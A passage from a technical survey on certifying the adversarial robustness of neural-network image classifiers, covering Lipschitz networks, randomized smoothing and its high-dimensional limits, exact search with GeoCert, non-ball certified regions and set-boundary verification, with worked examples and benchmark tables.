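The product of the layers' constants is a valid L, because if one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. A ReLU has constant 1. In the infinity norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The first layer of the example has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1/2), so its constant is 2. The last layer has one row, (1, −2), so its constant is 3. The example network outputs the margin itself, so the factor 2^(1/q) is unnecessary. Dividing the margin of 1 by L = 2 × 3 gives a certified radius of 1/6.

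This radius is half the one from intervals. The product allows ReLU(a) to fall by 2r and ReLU(b) to rise by 2r. But ReLU(a) is zero at the origin, so it cannot fall, and ReLU(b) can rise by only 1.5r.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant of the margin certifies a radius of only 1/3. Where a is negative and b is positive, the margin is 1 − 2x_1 − x_2, which can fall at a rate of 3 in the infinity norm. An attacker would have to increase both inputs equally to reach this rate, but doing so from the origin makes a positive, and the margin then falls at a rate of only 1. The certified radius is small because it is computed from the steepest rate, whether or not an attacker can sustain that rate.

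The next table gives, for each of two norms, the limit below which each method certifies the example. For the l2 norm, the interval method starts from the exact ranges of a and b over the ball.

| Method | Infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 0.167 | 0.251 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Intervals | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | 0.680 |
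| Linear bounds after one split | 1 | 1 |

### Networks with constant 1

Lipschitz certificates take little computation because L is a property of the whole network, so once it is known, a single evaluation gives an input's margin and hence its radius. But for an ordinary trained network, the product of the layer constants is usually so large that the radii are too small to be useful. A better estimate of L alone may not help much, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the images.

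Researchers build networks in which every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of these constants, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, is also 1. Training then can't increase the margins by scaling up all the scores, and has to move the decision boundary instead.

For the l2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing each matrix by this value would give a constant of 1, but the resulting layers can shrink other directions severely. After many such layers, the scores would hardly change with the input, and the margins would be far smaller than the distances to the boundary. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

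Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of up to two billion parameters in this way. Four kinds of operation keep the constant at 1:

- Orthogonal matrices mix the channels, which are the different features computed at each position of the image.
- Some channels move by one position, which mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image.
- An absolute value replaces the ReLU on a fixed share of the channels.
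- The last step before classification takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions.

The shifts replace convolutions, which compute weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all l2 distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

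LipNeXt updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small skew-symmetric one, because an ordinary gradient step would make the original matrix non-orthogonal. To save time, it usually computes only the first few terms of the exponential's power series, and at the end of every epoch it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Rounding can still leave the stored matrices slightly non-orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant of the network that actually runs may not be exactly 1.

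### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no information about the inside of the network. It takes any base classifier f and defines a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest,

where every entry of the noise η is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often on noisy copies of x.

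Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class A, and p_B that of the runner-up B. If the input moves by δ, the worst base classifier with these probabilities is the one for which p_A falls fastest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, its region for A is a half-space whose boundary is at a right angle to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and this is a one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so that Φ^-1(0.99), for example, is 2.326. The boundary of the half-space is at distance σΦ^-1(p_A) from x, and after the move the probability of A is still at least

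Φ(Φ^-1(p_A) − ‖δ‖_2/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ^-1(p_B) + ‖δ‖_2/σ). The first is larger than the second whenever ‖δ‖_2 is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ^-1(p_A) − Φ^-1(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this gives R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.163.

The certified set is the open l2 ball of radius R, because the classes may tie at distance exactly R.

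### The guarantee is for the smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and does not guarantee the prediction of f itself on a single image. For example, the two-ReLU network predicts the second class exactly where x_1 > 1 and 2x_1 + x_2 > 1. With σ = 1, noise around the origin lands in this region with probability 0.151, so the certified radius is Φ^-1(0.849) ≈ 1.03, which is larger than the network's own robustness radius of 1. At (1.02, 0), the network predicts the second class, while the smoothed classifier still predicts the first.

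Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the usual procedure draws a few noisy copies to guess the class A, then many more to estimate its probability. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the share of these copies classified as A to compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with a chosen probability, typically 99.9%. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius simplifies to σΦ^-1(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A.

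Sampling also limits the maximum radius. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the 99.9% lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or about 1.91 for σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is 3.20σ, or 1.60. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a failure probability of 0.1% each produces up to ten wrong lower bounds on average. The radii computed from those bounds may still be correct, but they are not proven.

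Running the smoothed classifier g also requires sampling. The theorem guarantees that g(x') = g(x) for every x' in the ball, but a program only estimates g(x') from noisy copies of x' and may return the wrong class if the vote among them is close.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that a tight bound requires 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations of the network per input. It also shows that certified accuracy falls sharply unless the base classifier was trained on noisy images. Its method avoids most of the evaluations by approximating the network with a linear function near the input, deriving an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and sampling from that distribution instead. The resulting confidence bound covers the sampling error but does not by itself cover the error of the linear approximation, which can be large because the noise moves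 a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 28 when σ = 0.5.

### From l2 radii to the infinity norm

The largest infinity-norm ball inside an l2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. The radius of 1.163 therefore shrinks as follows:

| Input | d | Infinity-norm radius | In brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.0210 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0030 | 0.76 |

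In the second case, the original is the only 8-bit image in the certified cube, because any change to an entry is at least one full step. The l2 ball still contains many others, such as those in which a single entry changes by any amount.

More noise would increase the radius, but only up to a point. Certifying 8/255 in the infinity norm for the larger images with p_A = 0.99 would require a σ of about 5.2, which is more than five times the whole brightness range, and a classifier could hardly recognise anything through that much noise.

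### Which noise suits which norm

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm because its distribution is the same in every direction. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) studies which noise is best for other norms. It starts with noise that is uniform on a convex set S of volume 1. Shifting the input by v also shifts this set, and changes each class probability by at most the volume of the shifted set that lies outside S. For a small shift, this volume is about ‖v‖_2 times the area of the projection of S along v.

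The best S minimizes the largest such volume over all moves the attacker may make. Suppose the attacker has a small l1 budget r in two dimensions. The worst move exposes an area of r for an axis-aligned square of area 1, 1.13r for a disc of area 1, and 1.41r for an l1 ball of area 1. The square, which is an infinity-norm ball, is therefore the best of the three against an l1 attacker.

In general, the answer is the Wulff crystal of the attacker's ball. Physicists have studied Wulff crystals since 1901, when George Wulff proposed them as the shapes crystals take to minimize their surface energy. For a vector x, the average of |x·y| over all corners y of the attacker's ball is a norm of x, and Yang and colleagues define the Wulff crystal as the unit ball of the dual norm. The l1 ball has corners at ±1 on every axis, so the average is the l1 norm divided by the dimension d, and the Wulff crystal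 is a cube.

| Attacker's norm | Wulff crystal |
|---|---|
| l1 | cube |
| l2 | l2 ball |
| infinity norm, d = 2 | rhombus |
| infinity norm, d = 3 | rhombic dodecahedron |

For the infinity norm in higher dimensions, the crystal is the sum of 2^d line segments, one for each corner vector, and there is no simple way to sample from it. An l2 ball is a good substitute when d is large, because the largest volume that a small move can expose approaches the minimum as d grows, even though the ball's shape does not converge to the crystal's. For a cube or an l1 ball, this volume does not approach the minimum.

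Yang and colleagues also prove a version for noise that is not uniform. Among densities whose level sets have given volumes, those with level sets shaped like the Wulff crystal give the largest radii for inputs where p_A is only just above 1/2. The theorem does not cover more confident predictions, and for these another shape can be better. Uniform noise on the cube [−λ, λ]^d shows why. A move by v exposes at most a share ‖v‖_1/(2λ) of the cube, so the certified l1 radius is 2λ(p_A − 1/2). The next table compares it with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, 0.5 per entry, for which λ = 0.866:

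| p_A | l1 radius, cube | l1 radius, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.849 | 1.163 |

Cube noise nevertheless did best in their l1 experiments, where the noise level was chosen separately for each radius. At an l1 radius of 2, it raised certified accuracy over the earlier Laplace noise from 16% to 43% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 42% on ImageNet. For the l2 norm, other noise with spherical level sets performed about as well as Gaussian noise but did not surpass it.

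### Limits in high dimension

No choice of noise removes the factor √d for the infinity norm. Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove this in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) for noise drawn independently for each entry from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. They consider a base classifier whose prediction depends only on the sum of all entries. The noise changes this sum by a random amount with standard deviation σ√d, because most of it cancels. An attacker who raises every entry by t changes the sum by td, so a t of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the prediction.

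In full, if p_A is at least 1/2, no lp radius above

σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

is provable from p_A and p_B alone. For σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and d = 3072, the limit in the infinity norm is 0.064. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.021, so any other noise of this kind could improve the radius by a factor of three at most. Cube noise, which is so good against l1 attackers, does far worse here. Its infinity-norm radius is always below 2λ/d, which for λ = 0.866 is about a seventh of a brightness step, however confident the prediction.

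The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to any noise distribution, even one that varies from input to input, provided that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives noticeably different probabilities at the two. This condition excludes noise so strong that the smoothed classifier becomes useless. For predictions that are not too confident, the certified lp radius is then at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the input dimension. This bound shrinks as d grows when p is above 2 and stays constant when p is between 1 and 2. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d for every p.

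Both results limit only what one can prove from the class probabilities. A method that uses more information about a particular classifier could prove a larger radius. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that does so, but it is 100 times slower than theirs.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

The table gives results from papers published in 2026. For the retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues, it lists the configuration with the highest certified accuracy among those they report in detail. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

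| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | infinity, 0.3 | retuned interval training | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | infinity, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 2/255 | retuned MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.4% |
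| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 8/255 | retuned interval training | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | infinity, 1/255 | retuned MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| TinyImageNet | infinity, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| TinyImageNet | infinity, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.9% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
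| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Accuracies in different norms are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change all entries by equal amounts of only 0.65/255, while an infinity-norm radius of 2/255 allows changes of 2/255. The l2 ball of radius 108/255 contains a cube of radius 1.95/255. LipNeXt's 55.8% for that ball therefore also holds for the cube, but it is lower than the roughly 65% that the infinity-norm methods prove at 2/255.

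The small differences between the methods for the infinity norm depend heavily on tuning. CC-DIST had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 2/255 in De Palma's experiments, but only 59.8% when Melis and colleagues reran it with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. This 4.6-point difference is larger than any gap between the three methods in the table at that radius.

Kaulen and colleagues re-evaluated four methods to separate improvements in the methods from the effects of tuning. They gave each method the same number of trials and used an optimizer to search for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, plain interval training, which dates from 2019, performed about as well as its successors, so they conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. On TinyImageNet, the newer methods were clearly better, and tuning raised MTL-IBP's certified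 accuracy from 27.7% to 30.7%.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the share of new images that would receive a certificate. Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their performance on the test set, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. The individual certificates are valid in either case.

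Networks with Lipschitz constant 1 have done better at the larger infinity-norm radius, 8/255. SortNet, an earlier design without ReLUs, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy there, about five points more than any network in the table, but only 56.9% at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

Larger networks have improved certified accuracy for the l2 norm. On ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks from 14.2% to 22.4%. On a subset with 400 classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. CIFAR-10 is too small for larger networks to help on their own. With only the original training images, quadrupling the number of parameters lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The 55.8% in the table required additional training images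 from a generative model.

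## The full robust region and certified sets that are not balls

The methods described so far certify balls, but the set of inputs that share a prediction is rarely a ball. In a ReLU network, it consists of flat-sided pieces. For a small network, a program can explore these pieces one at a time until it finds the exact robustness radius.

### Polytopes that fit face to face

A ReLU is on when it outputs its input instead of zero. A ReLU network is affine on any set of inputs that turn on the same ReLUs. These inputs satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU, so they form a polytope, a convex set with flat faces. A facet is a face with one dimension fewer than the polytope.

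Jordan and colleagues prove that these polytopes form a polyhedral complex, meaning that any two that touch meet along a whole face of each. Square tiles in a grid fit together this way, but bricks in an ordinary wall do not, because each brick rests on parts of two others.

The proof adds the ReLUs one at a time. A ReLU in the first layer switches along a hyperplane, which cuts every polytope it crosses. In a later layer, the input to a ReLU has a different affine formula on each polytope, so the surface where it switches can bend from one polytope to the next. But this input is continuous, so neighbouring formulas agree on the shared face and the two cuts meet there. The surfaces where two scores are equal cut the polytopes in the same way, so the decision region is a polyhedral complex too.

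This property limits the number of parts in the region's boundary. Jordan and colleagues construct k freely overlapping polytopes in n dimensions, each with only two flat sides, whose union has a boundary with on the order of k^(n−1) convex parts. In a polyhedral complex, the number of boundary parts never exceeds the total number of facets.

### GeoCert

GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, finds the nearest boundary facet without examining all of them:

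1. Start in the polytope that contains the input, and put its facets in a queue ordered by their lp distance from the input.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
3. Otherwise cross it. If the polytope on the other side is new, add its facets to the queue. Go back to step 2.

Computing each distance requires solving a linear program for the l1 and infinity norms and a quadratic program for the l2 norm. For almost all weights, crossing a facet switches exactly one ReLU.

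The two-neuron network from the last section has the margin 1 + ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(b), with a = x_1 + x_2 and b = x_1 + x_2/2. Its four polytopes all meet at the origin, so a better starting point is (0.2, −1), where both ReLUs are off. The table shows the search in the infinity norm.

| Step | ReLUs that are on | Margin | New facets and their distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | b = 0 (0.2); a = 0 with x_1 ≤ 0 (1) |
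| Cross b = 0 | b | 1 − 2x_1 − x_2 | a = 0 with x_1 ≥ 0 (0.4); decision boundary 2x_1 + x_2 = 1 (0.8) |
| Cross a = 0 | a and b | 1 − x_1 | b = 0 with x_1 ≤ 0 (1); decision boundary x_1 = 1 (0.8) |

The two nearest facets left in the queue are on the decision boundary, so the robustness radius is 0.8. GeoCert never enters the fourth polytope. The two facets on the line a = 0 have different distances because a facet is only part of its hyperplane, and the nearest point of the line lies on just one of them. When the search starts from the origin, the first four distances are zero and it stops at 1, the radius that branch-and-bound found.

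To see why GeoCert's answer is exact, suppose the search stops at distance t but some failure z is closer. The segment from the input to z starts in an explored polytope and must leave the explored part of the decision region at z or earlier. It leaves through a facet that is still in the queue and closer than t, but GeoCert would have removed that facet before stopping.

By the same argument, the distance to the nearest facet in the queue is always a lower bound on the robustness radius, so stopping GeoCert at any time still gives a valid certificate.

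Lipschitz constants make the search shorter, because they show that the decision boundary is far from any point with a large margin. GeoCert can therefore order facets by the smallest value of

‖y − x‖ + min_j (F_c(y) − F_j(y)) / L_j

over the points y of the facet, where L_j bounds how fast the gap to class j can change. The second term is zero on the decision boundary, so the final answer stays the same. On MNIST, this change reduced the average number of polytopes explored from 90 to 27.5 for a network with 40 ReLUs.

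Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images of handwritten 1s and 7s. For a network with 70 ReLUs, the infinity-norm radius averaged 0.191, and GeoCert took 1.3 seconds per image to find it. Mixed-integer programming, which encodes each ReLU's state as a 0-or-1 variable, took 0.9 seconds. Fast-Lip, a Lipschitz method, took 0.01 seconds but certified an average radius of only 0.136. In the l2 norm, GeoCert was almost four times slower than mixed-integer programming on a network with 40 ReLUs.

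On a network with 60 ReLUs, neither of the exact methods, GeoCert and the mixed-integer method, finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had always proved the larger l2 radius by then, for example 2.25 against 2.0. Some of the difference arises because the mixed-integer method tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

The exact radii also show how much attacks can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On average, the adversarial examples GeoCert found were 31.6% closer to the input in the l2 norm than those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack.

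### The cost of an exact answer

Complete verification is NP-complete for the infinity norm, and Jordan and colleagues also cite a proof that even approximating the robustness radius is hard in the l1 norm. The NP-complete problem is to decide whether the ball of radius ε contains a failure. If it does, the failing input is a short proof, which anyone can check by running the network once. A certificate has to prove that the ball contains no failure. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

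This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier. A network with 70 ReLUs could have up to 2^70 polytopes, but in the experiment above a ball of the average robustness radius intersected only about six.

Large networks still require long searches, and faster programs shorten them without changing how the time grows in the worst case. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that the lower bound on the margin in branch-and-bound nearly always rises with each further split. Their program therefore splits several ReLUs at once and searches for the depth at which the bound turns positive, instead of computing the bound after every split. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

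### What a ball leaves out

Even the exact robustness radius describes only the nearest part of the boundary. Suppose both inputs of the two-neuron network range from −5 to 5, so the valid inputs fill a square of area 100. The first class wins except where x_1 ≥ 1 and 2x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1. The next table compares sets around the origin on which the first class wins.

| Set | Limits on x_1 | Limits on x_2 | Area |
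|---|---|---|---|
| Largest infinity-norm ball | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| Largest symmetric box | −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 | 20 |
| Largest box of any kind | −5 to 1 | −5 to 5 | 60 |
| Whole decision region | – | – | 64 |

The ball extends only 1 in every direction because x_1 cannot go further to the right. A box with unequal sides can extend further along x_2. An asymmetric box can also extend left to x_1 = −5, since the network makes no errors on that side.

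A verifier that fails to certify a whole ball may still have proved part of it robust. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, keep the part of the ball where the linear lower bounds on the margin are positive. For the two-neuron network and the infinity-norm ball of radius 0.6 around the origin, one such bound is 0.1 − x_1/2. It is negative at x_1 = 0.6, so an ordinary verifier returns "unknown", but it is positive wherever x_1 < 0.2, which is two thirds of the ball. Choosing the slope α = 1 gives the bound 0.1 + x_2/2 instead. Both bounds are valid throughout the ball, so a point is certified if either is positive there, and together they certify 89% of the ball.

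Liu and colleagues use these partial results to speed up the search for the largest radius their method can certify. In the example, the failed attempt at 0.6 still proves that the ball of radius 0.2 is safe, which gives a binary search a better starting point.

### Boxes

Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, compute asymmetric boxes with a program called Amoeba. Amoeba gives every input entry its own lower and upper limit and maximizes the box's volume, while requiring interval bounds to prove that the network predicts the correct class throughout the box.

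Amoeba was tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of clothing. For one network, the geometric mean of the side lengths of its box was 1.41 times that of a cube and 1.33 times that of a symmetric box. Computing the box took 0.3 seconds longer per image than computing the cube. Each image has 784 pixels, so the volume of the box was 1.41^784 times that of the cube, or about 10^117 times.

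Li and colleagues also use the short sides to find the pixels that matter most to a network. For an adversarially trained convolutional network, these pixels traced the outline of the boot in a picture of one. For a fully connected network, they formed the shape of a coat whatever the image showed. These maps should be read with some caution, because a box can often grow in one entry by shrinking in another, and Amoeba chooses between such boxes by volume.

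### Ellipsoids from uneven noise

Randomized smoothing certifies an ellipsoid if the noise has a different standard deviation σ_i for each entry. Dividing each entry by its σ_i turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise, for which the usual theorem gives an l2 ball of radius R = (Φ^-1(p_A) − Φ^-1(p_B))/2. In the original units, the certified changes satisfy

(δ_1/σ_1)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² < R².

This is an ellipsoid with semi-axes σ_iR. Uniform noise on a box with unequal sides gives a stretched l1 ball in the same way.

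*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) chooses the σ_i separately for each image. It maximizes the volume of the ellipsoid while keeping the shortest semi-axis at least as long as the best radius found with equal noise in all entries. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on images with Gaussian noise. For each ellipsoid, the l2 radius is that of the largest ball inside it.

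| Noise | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 | Average l2 radius | Average geometric mean of the semi-axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every image | 51% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Equal in all entries, tuned per image | 62% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| Unequal, tuned per image | 77% | 1.449 | 1.772 |

Tuning the noise to each input can invalidate the certificate, because the smoothing theorem assumes the same noise at the original input and at the attacked one. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and predicts B between 0.1 and 0.2 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1 at the input 0, only 4% of the noisy copies get B, so the certified radius is about 1.76. If the system then uses σ = 0.01 at the input 0.15, nearly all copies get B, so the prediction changes well inside the certified ball.

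Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the problem and store every certified region with its class. A later input that falls in a stored region gets that region's class. This protects an image only if the system certified it before the attacker's version arrived. Predictions also become slower as the memory fills up.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the rescaling argument to many kinds of noise and norms. It reports certified accuracies up to 182.6% higher than those of earlier methods at large radii. The noise follows a fixed pattern (weaker in the middle of the image than at the edges), a pattern learned for a whole dataset, or a pattern that a small network generates for each image. The first two are sound because they use the same pattern for every input.

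For the third, Hong and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes the noise chosen for the clean image stays fixed when an attacker changes the image. But a deployed system does not have the clean image, and their prediction algorithm generates the noise from the input it receives. The guarantee therefore does not cover the deployed classifier, and the example above applies to that classifier too.

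### Regions from the gradient

Smoothing can also certify a larger set without changing the noise. The usual certificate assumes the worst base classifier consistent with the observed class probabilities. That classifier assigns class A to a half-space. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also estimates the gradient of class A's probability with respect to the input, which rules out some of the worst cases.

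Suppose the gradient is zero. A half-space would have a non-zero gradient, so it cannot be the right classifier. The worst remaining case is a slab with the input in the middle, and solving their equations for it gives a larger l2 radius:

| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

When the gradient is non-zero, the certified region is convex and symmetric around the gradient's direction. It extends furthest in the direction that makes class A more likely and least in the opposite direction. The l2 radius is the distance to the region's boundary in that opposite direction, so using the gradient often increases it only slightly. An l1 attacker does best by changing a single input entry. In high dimensions, such a change is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and the region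 extends further that way.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the gain was marginal in the l2 norm but clearly larger in the l1 norm and against attackers who can change only the red channel. Uniform noise still gave better l1 certificates, although it does poorly in the l2 norm.

Estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image, so Mohapatra and colleagues estimate only the gradient's l2 and infinity norms, using 200,000 copies. Infinity-norm certificates require the gradient's l1 norm, which is much harder to estimate, and even 4 million copies brought only a small improvement.

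Gaussian smoothing makes the class probabilities so smooth that all their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere. Enough higher derivatives could therefore, in principle, overcome the high-dimensional limits from the last section, but nobody has a practical way to estimate that many.

### Moving the centre

In *LEVIS*, Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024) look for large safe sets anywhere in the region instead of around a given input. The first version of their method, LEVIS-α, finds the failure nearest to the ball's centre and several others in perpendicular and opposite directions, then moves the centre to their average, repeating this until the radius settles. For a bounded region, they prove that the final ball touches the boundary at two nearly opposite points.

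They tested it on a three-input network that predicts power flows in a small electricity grid, counting any output above a set limit as a failure. Around a fixed starting point, the exact infinity-norm radius was 16.2, while a Lipschitz bound certified a radius of 4.5. Moving the centre gave radii three to nine times as large as those of the fixed-centre methods.

A large ball elsewhere in the region does not make the original input more robust. In the two-neuron network, moving the ball's centre from the origin to (−10, 0) raises the radius from 1 to 11, but the origin is still at distance 1 from the nearest failure.

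LEVIS-β uses many balls to cover more of the region. It places each new centre just inside the surface of an earlier ball, where the network is known to be safe. On MNIST, most of these balls had a radius below 0.07, and in the power-flow example the smaller ones lay near the region's boundary.

For networks with hundreds of ReLUs, Chehade and colleagues use a faster solver that fixes most of the ReLUs' states before the exact search. It took 1.3 seconds per MNIST problem instead of 10.5, with an error of up to 0.004. This error is unsafe because if the solver misses the nearest failure and returns one slightly farther away, the resulting ball contains the nearer failure. The ball's radius is a certificate only when the solver's answer is provably optimal.

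### Volume or radius

A certified set is clearly better than any other certified set it contains, and Eiras and colleagues define a superior certificate this way. An ellipsoid contains an l2 ball with the same centre exactly when its shortest semi-axis is at least the ball's radius. Often neither set contains the other, and the comparison then depends on the measure used.

A certified region can have a large volume and still give almost no protection in some directions. Consider an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions whose semi-axis is 10^-10 along one input entry and 1.01 along each of the others. Its volume is more than 1,800 times that of the l2 ball of radius 1, because the 3,071 slightly longer axes more than make up for the short one. Yet it guarantees nothing against an attacker who changes that one entry by more than 10^-10. The geometric mean of the semi-axes, which both Eiras and colleagues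 and Hong and colleagues report, has the same flaw because it is the radius of a ball with the same volume, which is 1.002 in this example.

The radius of the largest ball inside the region has the opposite flaw, because it depends only on the shortest semi-axis. It would stay at 10^-10 even if all the other semi-axes were a thousand times longer. In the ImageNet experiments of Eiras and colleagues with uniform noise, unequal noise raised the average l1 radius only from 0.729 to 0.730, but raised the geometric mean from 0.729 to 1.513. Which measure is more relevant depends on which changes an attacker can make.

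If those changes are known, one can test directly whether the certified set contains them. For example, suppose an attacker can change entry i by at most ε_i. The corners of this box are its furthest points from the centre of the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid covers every possible attack exactly when

(ε_1/σ_1)² + … + (ε_d/σ_d)² < R².

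## When checking the boundary of the input set is enough

A linear margin is always smallest on the surface of a norm ball, so a verifier for linear classifiers could ignore the ball's interior. For other classifiers, this can miss a failure. Take a classifier with two inputs and the margin

m(x) = ‖x‖_2² − 0.01

on the closed l2 ball of radius 0.8 around (0.5, 0). The point of the surface closest to the origin is (−0.3, 0), where the margin is 0.08, so the margin is at least 0.08 on the whole circle. At the centre it is 0.24. But the origin is also inside the ball, and there the margin is −0.01. The failures form an island, a disc of radius 0.1, which the circle surrounds without touching.

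Some networks cannot have such islands. For them, a proof about the boundary of the input set also covers the interior.

### Homeomorphisms and open maps

A homeomorphism maps one set one-to-one onto another, and both the map and its inverse are continuous. An open map sends every open set to an open set. On the real line, doubling is both. Squaring is neither, since it sends the open interval (−1, 1) to [0, 1), which is not open. The map that keeps only the first coordinate of a point in the plane is open but not a homeomorphism, because many points share the same image.

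Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) use both properties in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*. Let X be a compact set of inputs, N the network and Y the set of outputs N(x) for x in X.

If N is a homeomorphism between closed sets X and Y in R^n, it maps the boundary of X exactly onto the boundary of Y. By Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain, a continuous one-to-one map from an open subset of R^n into R^n is open. N therefore maps interior points of X to interior points of Y, and its inverse maps interior points of Y to interior points of X. The remaining points of X must then map onto the remaining points of Y, and these are the boundary points because both sets are closed.

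An open map gives a weaker result. If x is an interior point of X, some open ball around x lies in X. The image of this ball is an open set that contains N(x) and lies in Y, so N(x) is an interior point of Y. Every boundary point of Y must therefore come from the boundary of X. However, a boundary point of X can map to the interior of Y. For example, keeping only the first coordinate maps the unit disc onto [−1, 1] and sends the boundary point (0, 1) to the interior point 0.

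### From the boundary to the whole set

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, wanted to prove that every output of a network lies in a given safe set S. Robustness is a special case, in which the outputs are scores and S contains the score vectors where the predicted class wins. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the boundary of the input set X.
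2. With any sound method, such as interval bounds, compute a set that contains all outputs of this boundary.
3. Return "safe" if that set lies in S, and "unknown" otherwise.

The idea comes from the analysis of differential equations. According to *Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets*, earlier work used the fact that the map from a system's starting state to its later state is a homeomorphism.

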